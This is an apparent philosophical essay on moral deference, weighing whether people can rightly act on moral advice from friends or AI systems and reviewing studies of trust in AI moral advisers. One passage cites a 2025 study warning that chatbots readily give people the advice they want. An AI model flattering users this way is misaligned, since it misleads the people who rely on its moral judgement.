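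The philosopher Julia Markovits thinks that people can deserve moral credit for acting on testimony. If a doctor tells a patient that a medicine is the best one for him, he has a good reason to take it, and by taking it he seems to do the right thing for the right reason. Hills answers that the doctor responds to evidence about the medicine, while the patient responds to what the doctor says. Similarly, a good moral adviser sees what makes an action right, and the person who follows her advice doesn't. This seems correct, but it shows only that Eleanor deserves less credit than a wise friend would, not that she deserves none.

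Robert Howell is more worried about what deference does to a person's character. His *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, written several years before chatbots could give moral advice, imagines an app that answers any moral question. He accepts that its users could gain moral knowledge. When finding the answer oneself would be burdensome, he thinks it might be right to defer almost always, though learning it without deferring would still have been better. But he thinks a virtuous person's judgements, feelings and motives fit together, and someone who learns from the app that she should give money to the needy may know this and feel no wish to do it. Hills points out that people who work out their duties for themselves may not care about them either, and that accepting someone else's judgement can be a first step towards a better character.

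Hills doesn't think everyone should always act as a virtuous person would. A temperate person has one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't drink any. Likewise, some people should develop their moral understanding, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

### Ordinary advice

Sliwa (2012, *In defense of moral testimony*) thinks Eleanor's case is misleading because it is so unusual. People often ask friends for moral advice and take it. For example, an engaged couple wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for the wedding. A journalist wonders whether it would be lying not to tell her family how dangerous her next trip is. Susan, a schoolgirl, can't decide whether her friends are teasing a new girl or bullying her.

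The couple and Susan have two good reasons to trust someone else's judgement. They may be biased, because the couple want the money and Susan likes her friends. Other people may also be better at drawing certain moral distinctions. Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays, which takes practice, and suggests that someone who grew up with many siblings may be quicker to notice unfairness.

Hills would say that taking advice differs from deferring, because a person who takes advice uses it to guide her own thinking. Sliwa replies that people who distrust their own judgement may need to stop thinking. For example, if Susan keeps reflecting after a friend has told her that some behaviour is bullying, she may find an excuse to do nothing.

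Sliwa explains the strange cases in other ways. Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save her. It is disturbing that he doesn't already know, but since he doesn't, he is right to ask. A woman asks her mother about every difficult decision so that she can blame her mother if it goes badly, which is wrong whether or not the question is moral. Eleanor's mistake is to rely on one friend about a question that divides thoughtful people. If experts disagreed about whether her painting was a real Monet, she couldn't settle that by believing one of them either.

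Sliwa also answers the argument about moral worth by arguing that asking a more reliable person because one wants to do the right thing is itself a morally worthy action. If Sam had trusted his own poor judgement and happened to save the child, he would still deserve blame for taking the risk. She thinks he would be even more to blame if he had refused advice in order to give his action moral worth.

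### The risk to other people

Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, argues that people sometimes have a duty to defer. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are sometimes unsure whether an action would be wrong.
2. Other things being equal, they have a duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly.
3. Sometimes someone else is more likely than they are to judge the action correctly.
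4. In such a case, they run less risk by following that person's judgement than by following their own.
5. So they ought to defer, unless they have a stronger reason not to.

The desire to understand is not usually a strong enough reason to refuse to defer. Suppose a nurse often has to decide whether it would be wrong to restrain a confused patient, and an adviser judges such cases more accurately than she does. If she insists on deciding for herself to develop her own moral understanding, she will make avoidable mistakes. Her refusal looks self-indulgent because those mistakes harm her patients. Even Knutzen, who is more sympathetic to Hills, says that refusing to defer can be reckless when someone else is better placed to judge.

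The argument can apply even if Eleanor doesn't believe the system. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it is right. If she keeps eating meat, she risks doing something seriously wrong, while if she stops, she loses some meals she enjoys. She could reasonably act on the conclusion without believing it. The decision is harder when either choice might wrong somebody, as with the nurse, because there is no safe option.

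One could reject the second step by saying that our duty is to avoid wronging others, not to minimise the risk of doing so. If eating meat is in fact permissible, Eleanor wrongs nobody by ignoring the system. But we blame a man who fires a gun through a hedge without looking, even if he hits no one. The comparison isn't perfect, since he is ignorant of a fact, while Eleanor may know all about farming and still be unsure whether it is wrong.

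Enoch agrees that something is fishy about moral deference. In a version of the paper titled *Moral Deference*, he suggests that this is because moral emotions respond to particular good or bad things, and not to goodness or badness as such. Someone who sees a calf taken from its mother may feel pity, but it is hard to feel pity on learning only that a practice is wrong. Enoch thinks people are uneasy about any opaque evidence in moral matters, whether or not it comes from another person. If so, an unexplained moral verdict from an AI system should bother us for much the same reason as one from a friend.

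### Finding a moral expert

Enoch's third step assumes that people can tell who is more likely to be right. Sarah McGrath, whom Sliwa quotes, doubts this. We can test a weather forecaster by comparing her forecasts with the weather, but we have no "independent access" to the moral facts, so we have to check someone's moral judgements against our own moral reasoning.

Sliwa has three replies. First, if we can't check other people's moral judgement independently, we can't check our own either, so the lack of a check is no reason to prefer our own. Second, we trust people in other areas without an independent check. We can judge whether someone sees well only by using our own senses, and whether she is good at mathematics only by using our own mathematics or that of people we trust. Third, Eleanor needs only someone who is reliable on the question at hand, not a general expert. She might have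 seen her friend judge similar matters well, or know that her friend has no stake in the outcome.

The first reply seems right, but it doesn't show that anyone is reliable. The second is weaker than it was in 2012, because mathematicians now have proof checkers and nobody has built anything comparable for moral questions.

This is a serious problem for the record of Eleanor's AI system. A record of correct protein structures shows that a system agrees with experiments, but a record of sound moral judgement shows only that it agrees with the people who assessed it. Many respectable Europeans in 1700 saw nothing wrong with the slave trade, and they might well have approved of a moral adviser that defended it and rejected one that condemned it. A system that agrees with its assessors on 300 questions will probably agree with them on similar ones, but Eleanor can't infer from this whether to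 believe it when it disagrees with most people, which is when its advice would matter most.

People can still check some things. Many moral conclusions depend on facts, such as whether fish feel pain, which scientists can investigate. People can also test whether the system gives the same verdict when they change details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options or the race of the people involved. These tests can expose a bad system, but a system that gives consistent verdicts may still be wrong.

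An AI system may seem to lack one common source of bias about eating meat, since it doesn't enjoy meat itself. But it may learn biases from people, and *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) warns that chatbots can readily give people the advice they want.

The best remaining check is to look at the reasons. If the system says that farm animals suffer badly and that a moderate pleasure can't justify causing such suffering, Eleanor can ask whether each claim is true and what else would follow from them. Doing this will probably give her much of the understanding that Hills wants her to have. Good evidence for a moral conclusion is much harder to get in any other way, so if nobody can follow an adviser's reasons, we lose the most useful check on its advice.

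### What people do with an AI's moral advice

People say they are wary of moral advice from AI. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Simon Myers, Jim Everett and colleagues found in four studies of over 2,600 people that participants trusted human advisers more than AI ones, even when both gave the same advice. Participants were especially wary of AI advice based on utilitarian principles, which can justify harming some people for the greater good. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar preference among 6,896 people in 12 countries. But these people still tended to move their own judgements towards the AI's advice, particularly when it was based on duties or rules.

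People may also not know whether the ethical advice they are reading came from a human or an AI. ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026) describes a Wharton business school study in which people had difficulty telling them apart.

Three experiments tested whether people respond to an AI's reasons or just to its verdict, with conflicting results. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments*, people received advice on a dilemma, attributed to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser, and it influenced their judgements whether or not it came with an argument. One study in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) compared good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons. Good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons did, while absurd ones may have put them off. But in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026),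 which used 18 dilemmas, advice with reasons had about as much influence as social pressure from other people, and unexplained advice had less.

The differences may come from the dilemmas or from what the researchers compared the AI with. In the study by Landes and colleagues, people seem to have checked that the advice was not ridiculous and then accepted it, which the researchers found worrying. That check would catch an absurd argument but not a plausible bad one. None of the three experiments can show whether people became better at moral judgement, because moral dilemmas, unlike mazes and exam questions, have no agreed right answers.

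Other philosophers would change what the adviser does. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, worry that moral advice from machines could weaken people's skills, so they want AI advisers to inspire people to act well instead of telling them how to act. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* similarly argues that testimony can give people moral understanding if it is cooperative rather than deferential. Eleanor's system might ask her what she thinks farm animals feel, and what she would say to someone who treated a dog that way. This could help only with conclusions whose reasons people can grasp.

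### Acting rightly, deserving credit and justifying it to others

Suppose Susan asks an AI system whether her friends' pranks are bullying. It says they are, and she tells a teacher, although the pranks still look like teasing to her. The school punishes her friends.

Whether she *acted rightly* depends mainly on whether it was bullying. If it was, her lack of understanding didn't make it wrong to tell the teacher. If it wasn't, she may have done her friends an injustice, although she has a good excuse if she had reason to think the system's verdicts on such cases were more reliable than her own.

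Hills and Sliwa disagree about whether Susan deserves credit, and both seem partly right. She deserves credit for caring about the new girl enough to ask and for acting on an answer she didn't want, but not for seeing what was wrong with the pranks, because she didn't.

There is little evidence on how other people judge those who follow an AI's moral advice. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), researchers gave participants points worth real money and let them punish people who had behaved selfishly. The punishment was about the same whether an AI or a human had advised the selfish person. This suggests that people don't treat an AI's advice as a better or worse excuse than a person's. But the experiment only covered selfish behaviour, so it can't show how much people would praise Eleanor for giving up meat on an AI's advice, or Susan for telling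 the teacher.

A separate question is whether Susan can *justify what she did* to her friends. Eleanor hardly needs to justify giving up meat to anyone, since people are free not to eat it. But Susan's friends can fairly ask what was wrong with the pranks. If she says that a reliable system classified them as bullying, that explains why she believed the judgement, but it doesn't let her friends dispute it or learn what to do differently. The teacher might be able to explain that the new girl had asked them to stop and had started skipping lunch to avoid them. That would properly answer the friends' question, even though the answer didn't come from Susan.

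If nobody could supply such a reason, it is unclear whether the act could be wrong. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it is ruled out by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On his view, it is hard to see how an act could be wrong for reasons that no human being could grasp. Other philosophers think that moral truths don't depend on what people could accept or reject. On that view, an AI system might discover a wrong that is as far beyond us as the 549-move win in chess. But we have a tablebase for the chess position, and we would have nothing similar for checking whether the system had made a discovery or a mistake. Susan's friends would have been punished for something that neither they nor the teacher could recognise as wrong, and they would have to ask the system each time to avoid doing it again.
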